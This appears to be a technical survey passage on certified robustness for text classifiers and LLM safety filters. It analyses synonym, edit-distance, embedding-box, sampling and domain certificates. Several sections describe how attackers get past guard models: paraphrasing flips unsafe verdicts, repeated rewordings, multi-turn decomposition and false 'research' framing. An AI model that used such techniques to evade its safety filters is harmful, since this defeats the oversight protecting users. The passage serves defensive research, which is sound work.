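Suppose a verifier has certified that a classifier f gives the same label to every text in S(x), the set of texts that a synonym table permits for the review x = "the movie was good". Let h be a second classifier that agrees with f on S(x) and labels every other text "negative". The certified claim is also true of h, so it implies nothing about how f labels a text outside S(x).

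S(x) contains few paraphrases, because the variants that Jia and colleagues permit all have the same length and word order as the original. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that a classifier robust at "the movie was good" may still misclassify "an enjoyable thriller". No synonym table can produce that phrase, because it has three words instead of four. Even a paraphrase of the same length is rarely in S(x). To produce "I liked this film", the table would have to list "I" as a synonym of "the" and "liked" as a synonym of "movie".

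The researchers who introduced these certificates never claimed to cover paraphrase. Huang and colleagues list several attacks as "beyond the specification", including back-translation (translating a text into another language and back to produce a paraphrase) and automatic changes to sentence structure. Jia and colleagues left even insertions and deletions to future work. The 2026 method of Bouri and colleagues still covers only word substitutions.

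### Why a larger radius does not help

Edit-distance certificates do allow insertions and deletions, so a large enough radius would include any paraphrase. The trouble is what else it would include. Here the distances are in words:

| Text | Right label | Edit distance from the first text |
|---|---|---|
| the movie was good | positive | 0 |
| the movie was bad | negative | 1 |
| an enjoyable thriller | positive | 4 |

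The last distance is 4 because the two texts share no words, so each of the four original words must be substituted or deleted.

Suppose f labels the first two texts correctly. If its certified radius at the first were at least 1, f would label every text within one edit "positive", including "the movie was bad". But f labels that text "negative", so the radius must be below 1. Since edit distances are whole numbers, the certificate covers only the original sentence and not the paraphrase, which is four edits away.

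A classifier with a certified radius of four word edits around "the movie was good" would be useless, because four edits can turn that sentence into any text of four words or fewer, and the classifier would have to label "worst film ever" positive. Counting character edits instead doesn't help, since changing "good" to "bad" reverses the sentiment in 3 edits, while reaching "an enjoyable thriller", which is also positive, takes at least 17.

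A chain of radius-1 certificates at intermediate sentences cannot cross the gap. The proof applies to any sentence whose sentiment one word can reverse, so even the first sentence in the chain cannot have such a certificate.

More generally, if x and z have different correct labels and f classifies both correctly, the certified radius at x is smaller than the distance from x to z. This limit varies by task, so an accurate topic classifier can have a larger radius than an accurate sentiment classifier. A long review may also need many edits before its sentiment reverses, though paraphrasing it takes more edits too. Even the median radius of 10 words that random deletion reached on spam e-mails would not cover a light paraphrase, because replacing one word in ten of an average e-mail takes about 23 edits.

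The proof applies only to sets that contain every text within some distance. A hand-written list could instead include "an enjoyable thriller" and leave out "the movie was bad". A different distance would also work if it placed every paraphrase closer than the nearest text with another label. *Balanced Adversarial Training* describes distances that fail this condition with the term "distance-oracle misalignment", which comes from work on images by Tramèr and colleagues (2020). The "oracle" is an idealized judge that always gives the right label.

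That study also tried to correct the distances with training that pulls a text and its synonym variant together in the network's internal representation and pushes a text and its antonym variant apart. Without this correction, training RoBERTa for robustness to synonym swaps had cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 31% to 10% but raised that of antonym attacks from 56% to 67%, a bigger rise than for BERT. With the correction, antonym attacks succeeded only 33% of the time, but the success rate of synonym attacks rose back to 28%, so most of the robustness to synonyms was lost.

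### The filter sees only the text it receives

In a published test, the researcher has the original text and considers how an attacker could change it. A deployed filter receives only the attacker's finished text, p, and a certificate computed for p covers S(p), the set of permitted variants of p. If the filter has mislabelled p as safe, the certificate proves that all these variants get the same wrong label.

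Such a certificate can still show that word swaps did not change the filter's decision. If the synonym relation is symmetric and the attacker made p from an original text x by permitted swaps, then x is in S(p), so f(x) = f(p). This doesn't help if the filter would have missed x anyway, or if the attacker wrote p from scratch. Erase-and-check also depends on the starting text, because its proof requires the filter to detect the bare request.

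The attacker can also try one wording after another. If a filter caught each wording 90% of the time and its misses were independent, at least one of 22 wordings would get through about 90% of the time. Real misses are not independent, so the true figure could be much lower. Certified accuracy still does not account for these repeated attempts, because it is an average over test texts that nobody chose to fool the filter.

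Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured how often rewording changes the verdict of guard models, which are classifiers that check a language model's inputs or outputs. They had a small language model answer prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset, and then paraphrase each answer. They grouped the answers by the guard's safety score before paraphrasing, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the table, "unsafe" means a score of at most 0.25 and "safe" at least 0.75. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of answers for which at least one paraphrase flipped the label.

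| Guard model | Unsafe | Ambiguous | Safe | Average of the three | Average after consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 | 44.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 | 50.9 | 18.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 | 27.9 | 9.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 | 28.4 | 15.2 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 | 29.8 | 15.7 |
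| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 | 35.0 | 6.5 |

Paraphrasing reversed 36% to 75% of confident "unsafe" verdicts, but fewer than 1% of confident "safe" verdicts. An attacker wants the first kind of reversal. The exact rates are uncertain, since round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that some guards rated only a handful of answers confidently unsafe.

Some of the flips may also be correct. Pinneri and Louizos used a language model to check that each paraphrase kept the meaning. On a benchmark of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs the model accepted met the chosen standard. Precision rose to about 92% when it accepted only the pairs it was most confident about, but it then missed over 93% of the true matches. In one of their examples, the safety score rises from 0.21 to 0.90 when "Don't let anyone in" becomes "Prevent any unauthorized access",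 which is milder. Other failures are harder to justify, such as one guard's scores of 0.98 for "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.41 for "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", since both are harmless refusals.

The last column shows the effect of training each guard to give all paraphrases of an answer a common score. Flips became much rarer but did not disappear. Using the plain average as the common score made the guards more consistent partly by rating everything as safer, and their accuracy on a separate benchmark fell. Pinneri and Louizos avoided this with a more cautious target. They also tested styles not included in the training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. On these, training the larger Llama Guard reduced flips of confidently unsafe answers from 58% to 37%, but increased flips of confidently safe ones from 6.5% to 10%.

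### Messages and conversations

Certificates for single messages do not combine into a certificate for a conversation. A user might ask for one harmless fact after another about a person until the answers together reveal where that person can be found. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define this kind of failure formally. A conversation consists of turns t₁ to tₙ, each a user's message with the model's reply. The filter computes a risk score g(tᵢ) from one turn alone and flags the turn if the score reaches a threshold τ. Risk accumulates if the conversation as a whole breaks the safety policy, although:

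g(tᵢ) < τ for every turn i

Their definition also requires that a scorer with access to the earlier turns could detect the problem.

Suppose a verifier certifies every turn, proving that the score stays below τ for every text in each S(tᵢ). The filter then passes every permitted version of every turn. If the conversation is harmful as a whole, the certificates guarantee that the filter will fail to flag it under any of these small edits.

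A developer could instead certify a classifier that reads the whole transcript as one text. The certificate would then apply to the whole conversation, but the assistant's replies depend on the user's messages. If the user swaps one word in the first message, the assistant may answer differently, and the user's later messages may change in response. The new transcript can differ from the old one almost everywhere, so it can fall outside the certified set of small edits even though the user deliberately changed only one word.

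Reading the whole transcript can help a lot, but the evidence is mixed. Mishra and colleagues gave three general-purpose classifiers the full text of artificial eight-turn conversations, and all three separated the harmful ones from the harmless ones almost perfectly. They then tested two of them on 972 conversations with messages written by people. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random harmful conversation gets a higher risk score than a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The 1B version of Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695, while the small model Qwen3Guard scored 0.997. But the harmful and harmless conversations came from different collections, so a classifier could do well partly by recognizing the source.

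Guard models did much worse in *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark that divides harmful tasks for computer-using agents into steps. Given only the first step, no guard flagged more than 5% of the tasks. Given all the steps joined together, Llama Guard 3 8B did best, flagging 27%, while three sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged 15–17%. Part of the contrast with the AUROC results may come from the difference in measures. A high AUROC only requires harmful conversations to score above harmless ones, but a guard flags a task only if the score also passes its threshold. The guards in this test were also given only the instructions, not the agent's actions.

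The assistants that filters protect have a similar weakness. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compares stating a harmful objective in a single query with pursuing the same objective over several turns, where a simulated user bases each query on the assistant's earlier answers. All three assistants in the study gave far more harmful answers in the longer conversations, including assistants that had looked robust to the single query.

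### When the right label changes

Reframing presents the same content in a different setting or role, or for a different purpose, which can change the correct label. "My brother said the movie was good, and I will never trust him again" contains the entire earlier review but is negative. An insult that is abuse when sent to a colleague is evidence when quoted in a complaint to a moderator. A classifier that must keep its label under every such reframing will mislabel some of them.

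Users can also lie to safety filters about the context of a request. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests 14 language models on queries that look harmful but have a harmless purpose. The models see each query alone, with the purpose stated in the same message, and in longer conversations with or without an explanation. The design assumes that a good assistant should become more helpful once it knows the purpose. But Mishra and colleagues list repeated appeals to a "hypothetical" or to "research" as an attack method.

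Both views are reasonable, because some users state a real purpose and others invent one. An honest user and a dishonest one can send exactly the same text, and a classifier that receives only the text must then treat them alike. Whatever perturbation set the developer chooses, they still have to decide whether it is worse to misjudge the honest user or the dishonest one.

### Whether word-level robustness carries over

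Jia and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They call robustness to word substitutions "a necessary (but not sufficient) property of models that truly understand language", and hope their work will lead to robustness against wider kinds of attack. This robustness is necessary if every permitted swap preserves the correct label, since a classifier that understood the text would then label every variant correctly. But if the synonym sets contain faulty swaps, a classifier may fail the test because it understands the text. With edit distance, this happens even for simple sentences, since a perfect sentiment classifier has a radius of 0 at "the movie was good", by the proof above.

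A necessary property could still be a useful step if classifiers trained for it also got better at other things. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested this with three features of language that simple classifiers handle badly: negation ("this movie is not bad"), mixed sentiment (a bad film with good acting) and sarcasm. They trained fully connected networks and CNNs on SST-2, either normally or with interval bounds, and averaged the results of 20 networks in each setting. The interval training protected a small box around each word's vector, extending ε in each direction along every coordinate. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, first on sentences generated from templates and then on sentences from Barnes and colleagues' 2019 dataset.

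| Feature and network | Normal training | Interval training, ε = 0.001 | Interval training, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation, fully connected | 40.3 / 63.0 | 38.5 / 64.6 | 42.5 / 61.5 |
| Negation, CNN | 37.5 / 45.5 | 49.5 / 50.8 | 47.2 / 43.2 |
| Mixed sentiment, fully connected | 47.1 / 69.8 | 29.2 / 72.1 | 28.2 / 70.7 |
| Mixed sentiment, CNN | 47.6 / 55.1 | 54.0 / 45.9 | 44.9 / 55.1 |
| Sarcasm, fully connected | 51.4 / 71.3 | 43.3 / 55.8 | 44.1 / 52.2 |
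| Sarcasm, CNN | 48.0 / 30.7 | 63.5 / 57.8 | 16.5 / 15.9 |

Interval training raised accuracy in 10 of the 24 comparisons, lowered it in 13 and left it unchanged in one. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska mark four of these changes as statistically significant. The CNN's accuracy rose on negation templates and fell on sarcasm templates, while the fully connected network's fell on mixed-sentiment templates and on Barnes and colleagues' sarcastic sentences. The CNN results for sarcasm vary so much between networks that their averages mean little.

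This is fair evidence that interval training brings no general improvement in handling language, but weak evidence about certified classifiers in practice. The networks had only three layers and about 40,000 weights. The boxes were tiny, with ε at most 0.01 in a space of word vectors about 3.17 across. Many boxes probably contained no other word, so the networks may have learned little about synonyms. The normally trained networks were already close to guessing on the templates, despite an accuracy of about 90% on ordinary reviews. None of the three features is paraphrase, and negation, for example, reverses the correct label.

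Pretraining made a much bigger difference. BERT had the same 90% accuracy on ordinary reviews but scored 79% on the negation templates, 70% on mixed sentiment and about 85% on sarcasm. Training on examples of the feature also helped some networks. An LSTM trained with added examples of negation improved from 48% to 64% on the negation templates.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied how robustness to one kind of attack carries over to others in models that score texts. These include rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during its training. The table compares a normally trained reranker with rerankers trained on three kinds of altered text. The first two attacks edit an irrelevant passage until it ranks first. Their cells give the success rate,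 then the average number of editing steps. The third attack succeeds if adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raises its score.

| Training | Random character and word edits | Gradient-guided word swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.2% / 122 | 97.9% / 62 | 21.1% |
| On random edits | 75.6% / 270 | 95.2% / 106 | 23.0% |
| On inserted text | 96.2% / 112 | 100% / 52 | 0.2% |
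| On paraphrases | 95.9% / 114 | 98.3% / 55 | 21.1% |

Tamber and colleagues found that training a reranker on random edits also made gradient-guided swaps harder, but did nothing against inserted sentences. Training on inserted text nearly eliminated that attack but made the reranker slightly easier to fool with edits. Protection carried over more in reward models, where training on inserted text raised the average number of random edits an attacker needed from 98 to 163. Training on paraphrases gave the reranker no protection against edits. The experiment doesn't show whether training on edits would protect against paraphrases, because it did not use paraphrases as an attack.

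*Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) compares synonym swaps with paraphrases, using a classifier that identifies what role AI played in writing a text. The classifier's accuracy fell more when a language model rewrote whole sentences than when a program swapped in WordNet synonyms. But rewriting a text with a language model arguably changes the role AI played in writing it, so the classifier may have lost some of that accuracy by responding to a real change.

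None of these experiments tests a certified classifier on paraphrases of the texts it was certified on. A simple experiment could test whether certificates have any value beyond their own perturbation sets. A researcher could take all the texts that the classifier labels correctly, have people paraphrase them, and compare its accuracy on paraphrases of the certified and uncertified texts. The researcher would also need to run a normally trained classifier on the same paraphrases, to separate the effect of certified training from the possibility that certified texts are easier.

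## Certifying regions of paraphrases and samples of conversations

No simple distance separates the paraphrases of a sentence from sentences that mean something else, so a certificate that comes closer to meaning has to describe its inputs differently. Researchers have built regions from actual rewordings, randomly sampled paraphrases or conversations, and limited what a model can output regardless of the input.

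### Boxes around rewordings

New legislation requires some chatbots to disclose that they are machines. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, want to guarantee that a small classifier in front of the chatbot recognises when a user asks about this. Users might write "Are you a robot?", "Am I speaking with a person?" or "I'm a man, what about you?", and no synonym table connects these questions. The procedure has four steps:

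1. Take a question from the training data and generate rewordings of it, by adding typos, editing words or asking a language model to rephrase it.
2. Use a sentence encoder to turn the question and its rewordings into vectors.
3. Draw a box around these vectors.
4. Ask a verifier to prove that the classifier gives the right label at every point in the box.

The proof covers only the classifier, which has two layers and takes 30 numbers as input. It does not cover the encoder, which has 22 million weights in the main experiments.

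An upright box often fits the vectors badly. In two dimensions, the points (0, 0), (4, 4), (5, 3) and (1, −1) are the corners of a thin diagonal rectangle of area 8. The smallest upright box around them has area 25, and the verifier would have to prove that the label holds throughout the extra space. Casadio and colleagues therefore find the directions in which the vectors vary most and rotate the data so that these directions line up with the axes. The tightest convex shape around the vectors would fit even more closely, but it takes too long to compute in 30 dimensions.

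The verifier proves that the classifier gives the same label to every point in a box, but users send sentences rather than points. This mismatch is called the embedding gap. Most points in a box are not the vector of any sentence, so a proof can cover infinitely many points without covering a single new sentence. The encoder may also place a sentence with a different meaning inside the box, and the proof then guarantees that the classifier mislabels it. Nobody can list the sentences that belong to a box, because the encoder can't turn vectors back into sentences.

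Anyone can check whether a given sentence lies in a box by encoding it, but at that point they could simply run the classifier. The certificate is useful mainly as a forecast for sentences that nobody has written yet, so it matters how many of those fall inside. Casadio and colleagues report three measures:

- the share of boxes that the verifier certifies
- the share of unseen rewordings that fall inside a box
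- the share of sentences from the wrong class that fall inside a box

### The trade-off between proof and coverage

The tests used 3,400 questions that call for disclosure and 989 medical questions, which a chatbot might have to decline. The table compares boxes built from rewordings with cubes that extend a fixed distance in every direction around one question's vector. The disclosure questions were reworded through word edits, such as dropping or reordering words. The rewordings of the medical questions came from Polyjuice, a language model trained to produce variations of a sentence. ERAN is an incomplete verifier, and Marabou is a complete one. All figures are percentages for a normally trained classifier.

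| Dataset and regions | Certified by ERAN | Certified by Marabou | Unseen rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, cubes, distance 0.005 | 88.67 | not reported | 1.95 |
| Chatbot, cubes, distance 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.79 | 38.47 |
| Chatbot, boxes from rewordings | 1.80 | 11.69 | 47.67 |
| Medical, cubes, distance 0.005 | 97.86 | not reported | 0.09 |
| Medical, cubes, distance 0.05 | 5.00 | 37.96 | 28.49 |
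| Medical, boxes from rewordings | 50.09 | 61.57 | 28.74 |

The small cubes are easy to certify because they contain little besides the original question. On the medical data, they contained 10 of 11,209 unseen rewordings. Cubes ten times as wide contained over a quarter of them, but ERAN could certify only 5% of these larger cubes. A single box around all the chatbot questions, trimmed to exclude the known negative examples, contained 50.91% of the rewordings but could not be certified.

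Boxes built from rewordings reduce this trade-off. The medical boxes have about 200 times the volume of the wider cubes (in 30 dimensions, this requires sides only 19% longer), yet both verifiers certified more of them, so shape evidently matters as well as size. The gain in coverage is less convincing because the medical boxes contained almost exactly the same share of rewordings as the cubes.

Casadio and colleagues then trained the classifier on the most damaging points they could find inside the boxes. This raised the share that Marabou certified to 45.12% for the chatbot boxes and 82.24% for the medical ones. Training on the wider cubes raised their certified share to 18.46% for the chatbot and 62.57% for the medical data. The figures depend heavily on the verifier. For the trained medical classifier, one tool certified 29.10% of the boxes and another certified 88.41%.

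The last column of the table overstates what the certificates cover. It includes rewordings in boxes that no verifier certified, and the unseen rewordings were made from the same questions as the boxes, using similar programs. A later experiment counted only certified boxes, built from a mixture of typos, word edits and rephrasings by the language model Vicuna. With the best classifier, the certified boxes contained 70.6% of the medical rewordings but only 21.65% of the chatbot ones. In a separate test, the same classifier recognised about 94% of the reworded chatbot questions, so it classified most rewordings correctly without a proof.

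### Rewordings that lose the question

Few sentences from the wrong class ended up in certified boxes. For the best chatbot classifier, 101 out of 40,270 did (0.25%), and they lay in three of the 3,400 boxes. One of these sentences was "You a chump", a rewording of the negative example "Are you a chump?". No wrong-class sentence fell inside a certified medical box.

This measure doesn't detect errors introduced when the boxes are built. Casadio and colleagues report that one of Vicuna's paraphrases of "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If such a sentence helps to define a box, the box will contain it, and certifying the box proves that the classifier will mistake the sentence for a question about identity.

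Two annotators checked 50 of Vicuna's rewordings of chatbot questions and judged 20% and 24% of them mislabelled, though they often disagreed about which. Vicuna supplied 28% of the chatbot rewordings, so at those rates about 6% of the whole set no longer asked the question. The wrong-class measure excludes these sentences because they were generated from positive examples, and the coverage measure counts them as successes. Casadio and colleagues also tried discarding rewordings whose vectors pointed too far away from the original's. This filter removed a third of Vicuna's chatbot sentences, but it relies on the same encoder whose reliability is in doubt.

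### Sampling from a stated distribution

A tester can avoid regions altogether by drawing inputs at random and counting failures. Let p be the failure rate, the probability that a random draw from a stated distribution gets the wrong label. The distribution might be a language model's rephrasings of one question. The probability that n independent draws all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 300 draws without a failure, the 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

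(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The failure rate is therefore at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. Three failures in 300 draws would raise the limit to about 2.6%. This calculation is the Clopper–Pearson method, which dates from 1934.

An upper limit of 1% on the failure rate still allows the classifier to fail on some texts. Suppose the distribution contains 10,000 equally likely paraphrases and the classifier fails on one of them. A sample of 300 draws will miss it 97% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 draws without a failure, and even that sample could miss the failing paraphrase. An attacker who finds it can send it every time, however rarely random sampling would draw it.

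Randomized smoothing also relies on sampling, but its certificates cover every text in the perturbation set. With a sampling certificate, even knowing p exactly would not determine the label of any particular text.

Sampling requires only a way to draw inputs and judge outputs, so it works on commercial language models and for properties other than a label. To measure bias, for example, a tester could draw a random instruction, place it before a question about a man and the same question about a woman, and have a judge decide whether the two answers differ unfairly. If the judge found no bias in 300 such pairs, the upper limit on the rate of biased pairs would again be about 1% for instructions drawn this way.

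### Certified risk in conversation

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, apply this idea to whole conversations. They start from a graph whose nodes are questions that might elicit a dangerous answer, with links between questions of similar meaning. Each path through the graph gives a sequence of user messages. According to a plain-language account of the work, *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, the most demanding version imitates a user who steers the model towards harm by choosing each question in light of the earlier steps. A judge based on ChatGPT labels the responses as catastrophic or not, and the Clopper–Pearson method converts the count into lower and upper limits on the risk.

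If 10 of 50 sampled conversations ended in a catastrophic response, the 95% limits would be 10% and 34%. The lower limit is more useful for security because anyone can draw conversations from the same graph, so an attacker could expect to succeed at least 10% of the time. The upper limit applies only to users whose conversations follow the graph, and a more inventive attacker may succeed more than 34% of the time. The judge's mistakes affect both limits, since they measure how often it labels a response catastrophic.

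The certificate depends entirely on the distribution, so the distribution must be specified exactly. *Lumos* (2025) presents a programming language for doing this. A program sets the confidence level, the number of samples and the method for computing the limits, then describes how to draw one sample. The language can express the graph of Wang and colleagues, among other specifications. Adding a question to that graph changes the distribution, so the old certificate no longer applies.

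*C-SafeGen* (2026) uses a calibration sample to compute an upper limit on the risk of unsafe output. When developers test many settings, an unsafe one is more likely to pass by luck. If they test twenty unsafe settings, each with a 5% chance of passing, and the tests are independent, at least one will pass 64% of the time. *C-SafeGen* therefore limits the probability that any setting in the certified list exceeds the permitted risk.

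Guarantees for single turns weaken quickly over a conversation. If each turn stays safe with probability at least 0.95, regardless of earlier turns, the guaranteed probability that all ten turns of a conversation stay safe is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tightens this bound by dividing conversations into modes, which are groups of similar states in embedding space. Each mode, and each move between modes, has its own worst-case probability of staying safe, and the verifier searches for the sequence of modes with the lowest overall probability.

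For example, suppose the 0.95 limit applies only to turns on a sensitive topic, and other turns are safe with probability at least 0.999. If a ten-turn conversation can include at most two sensitive turns, the guarantee rises to about 0.90, ignoring the risk in moving between modes. If a user can stay on the sensitive topic throughout, the guarantee falls back to 0.60. The embedding gap applies here too, because the modes are defined by vectors rather than by what the messages mean.

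### Limiting the output for every prompt

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) use a certificate that covers all prompts, so they don't need to decide which ones are equivalent. They want to keep a specialised chatbot on its subject, so that nobody can, for example, use a health service's chatbot to plan tax fraud by adding a carefully chosen string of gibberish to the prompt. For a given response y, they look for an upper bound ε on the probability that the chatbot outputs y, whatever the prompt.

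Their method, VALID, uses two models. L is a capable language model that answers the prompt. G, the guide, is a much smaller model trained on text from the permitted domain, and it computes the probability of a response without seeing the prompt. The system works as follows:

1. L writes a response y, which is N tokens long.
2. The system returns y if L's probability for it is at most 2^(kN) times G's probability, where k is a threshold that the developer sets.
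3. Otherwise L tries again, up to T attempts in all, after which the system declines to answer.

The proof is short. For any prompt, if L's probability for y is above 2^(kN) × G(y), the system always rejects y. If it is not above that value, then L writes y with at most that probability in each attempt. Over T attempts, the probability that the system outputs y is therefore at most:

2^(kN) × T × G(y)

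The prompt does not appear in this formula, so no rewording, reframing or sequence of earlier messages can raise the limit.

Suppose L assigns a probability of 0.1 to each token of two ten-token responses. The guide assigns 0.05 per token to the response on the permitted subject and 0.01 per token to the other. With k = 2, a response passes if L's probability is at most four times the guide's per token, on average. The first response has a ratio of 2 and passes, while the second has a ratio of 10 and fails. Under a different prompt, L might assign the second response a probability low enough to pass, but with one attempt, the system would then output it with probability at most (4 × 0.01)¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

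The main drawback is that the system rejects good answers. Emde and colleagues tested a medical chatbot with Llama 3 8B as L and a guide with 184 million weights. With a threshold chosen only to tell medical answers from others, the system rejected 99% of the others and 1% of the medical ones. Certificates need a stricter threshold. With one strict enough to guarantee that no response in their off-topic test set had a probability above 10⁻⁵, the system rejected 15% of the medical answers.

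| Limit on each off-topic response | Score on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark |
|---|---|
| none | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

Emde and colleagues suggest a limit, ε, of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests per second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year. However, ε applies to each exact response separately, so the limit for a list of 1,000 forbidden responses can be 1,000 times as high. This makes paraphrase a problem for outputs as well as inputs. There may be a million ways to word the same advice on tax fraud, and a limit of 10⁻⁵ for each would add up to 10, which guarantees nothing because a probability can never exceed 1.

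The true total may be far lower. With a threshold that rejected 10% of the in-domain answers, 95% of the sampled off-topic responses had limits below 10⁻¹⁰. But Emde and colleagues consider the sum over all forbidden responses intractable, so they use the worst response in a finite sample. The formula gives a valid limit for any given response, but the maximum over the whole forbidden set remains unknown.

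Another drawback is that the guide doesn't use the prompt. In the paper's example, a tax chatbot may answer "Once a year." when asked how often a tax report is due. The same words are terrible advice for someone who asks how often to shower, but the guide can't distinguish the two cases. A small guide may also fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a medical chatbot with a certificate can still give dangerous advice.

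### Who chooses the generator

| Approach | What the guarantee covers | Who chooses the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes around rewordings | every point in each certified box | the developer, who picks the rewording program and the encoder |
| Sampling | the average over a stated distribution | the tester, who writes the distribution |
| Domain certification | every prompt, for one response at a time | nobody needs to generate prompts, but the developer picks the guide's training text and the list of forbidden responses |

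An attacker has no reason to use the developer's rewording program or the tester's distribution. Sampling is therefore better suited to ordinary use, where a developer can draw from real messages and expect future ones to be similar. The boxes offer a guarantee against a hostile user, but only for sentences that fall inside them, and four-fifths of the reworded chatbot questions fell outside.

Domain certification is the only approach here whose guarantee holds however the prompt is changed. It works because a guide trained on medical text gives very low probabilities to advice on tax fraud. A general-purpose assistant is supposed to discuss nearly every subject, including tax, so its guide would need training text on all of them and would give many unwanted responses much higher probabilities.

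## Why synonyms do not form separate classes

The simplest way to guarantee robustness is to put a program in front of the classifier that gives every variant of a text the same code. The classifier receives only the code, so it cannot treat the variants differently, and the guarantee requires no interval bounds or voting.

Giving all variants of a text the same code has no side effects only if the variants fall into separate classes. "Has the same code as" is an equivalence relation, so it is transitive, meaning that if x has the same code as y, and y has the same code as z, then x has the same code as z. If "is a variant of" is not transitive, the program has to give some pairs of texts the same code even though neither text is a variant of the other.

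Unlike synonyms, scrambled versions of words do form separate classes. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who may reorder a word's inner letters but not move its first or last. It encodes each word as its first letter, its inner letters in alphabetical order and its last letter, so this scrambling can't change the code. A few real words, such as "united" and "untied", share a code, so the classifier loses some information. Averaged over six classification tasks, BERT with these codes was 81.4% accurate however the attacker scrambled the words. Without the codes, it was 86.2% accurate on unaltered texts and 15.7% accurate under attack.

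### Codes for misspelled words

Ordinary typos are harder to handle. In the main experiment, the attacker may make one typo in every word by inserting, deleting or replacing a letter or swapping two neighbouring letters, again without changing the first or last letter. An SST-2 review then has about 10⁹⁷ variants on average. "Aut" is one typo away from both "at" and "aunt", so a program that gives each word the same code as all its typos has to give "at" and "aunt" the same code.

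Jones and colleagues link two words whenever they share a possible typo. "At" is linked to "abet" through "aet", and "abet" to "about" through "abot". A chain therefore connects "at" to "about", which share no typo. How to group the words depends on two competing goals:

- **Stability:** all variants of a text get the same code.
- **Fidelity:** different texts keep different codes.

A single code for every word is perfectly stable but useless. Giving each word its own code has perfect fidelity, but many typos then change the code. The first of two methods puts all the words that a chain connects into one group, which maximizes stability. The second starts with every word on its own and merges clusters only while this improves a weighted sum of the two goals. Its measure of instability is the number of codes that a word's typos can receive, weighted by the word's frequency. Its measure of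 lost fidelity is the squared distance between each word and the average of its cluster, also weighted by frequency. For a cluster of two words with frequencies a and b, the lost fidelity works out at:

2ab / (a + b)

Suppose 1,000 words of text contain "at" 5 times, "about" twice and "abet" 0.01 times on average. Merging "at" with "about" lowers fidelity by 20/7, or 2.86. Merging "abet" with "at" and leaving "about" on its own lowers fidelity by only 0.02 and stability by 0.01. Stability falls because a typo that fits several words gets the code of the most frequent one, so some typos of "abet" get the code of "about". Cutting the chain at "abet" is therefore clearly better than giving two common words the same code.

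After such a cut, some texts have more than one possible code. The verifier lists the codes and runs the classifier on each. With the second method, 66% of SST-2 reviews have only one possible code, and most of the rest have few enough to check quickly. This gives the true robust accuracy instead of a lower bound, and it works with any kind of network. The table gives averages over the six tasks, in per cent.

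| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | not computed |
| BERT trained with added typos | 83.1 | 12.2 | not computed |
| Typo corrector, then BERT | 78.2 | 35.3 | not computed |
| Codes for whole chains, then BERT | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Codes for balanced clusters, then BERT | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

The attack tried only a tiny fraction of the variants, so the robust accuracy of the first three classifiers is probably far lower than their accuracy under attack. Balanced clusters had higher clean and robust accuracy than whole chains, which suggests that perfect stability is not worth the loss in accuracy, even for typos.

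The codes reduce BERT's clean accuracy by 10 points on average, and by more on tasks that depend on exact wording. Clean accuracy fell from 93.8% to 83.1% on SST-2 and from 84.6% to 69.1% on MNLI, where the classifier has to compare two sentences. On RTE, a smaller task where the classifier only has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, robust accuracy was 49.8%, about what it would get by always giving the same answer if the labels were balanced.

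### One class for "good" and "bad"

Coding whole chains of words had already failed for synonyms when Jones and colleagues wrote that their framework "extends easily" to them. In 2019, Jia and colleagues considered giving one code to all words connected by chains of permitted neighbours. Of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, 19,122 fell into a single class, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A sentiment classifier that used these codes would lose the distinctions that matter most for its task. Most words outside the giant class would gain no protection, because they have no permitted replacements.

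A stricter distance limit would remove links and could break up the giant class, but it would also leave more words without synonyms. Nor are word vectors the only cause. Kamps and Marx (2002), in *Words with Attitude*, found a chain of only four links in WordNet, a database compiled by people:

good – sound – heavy – big – bad

Each neighbouring pair in the chain shares a sense, but that sense changes from one pair to the next. For example, "sound" and "heavy" can both describe deep sleep. Kamps and Marx note that the chain is not a mistake in the database, since several others are just as short, and they attribute it partly to the many uses of "good" and "bad". *Cross Comparison of Synonym Graphs in A Multi Linguistic Context* (2007) also links words without separating their senses, and it reports that a path often leads to a word with a different meaning.

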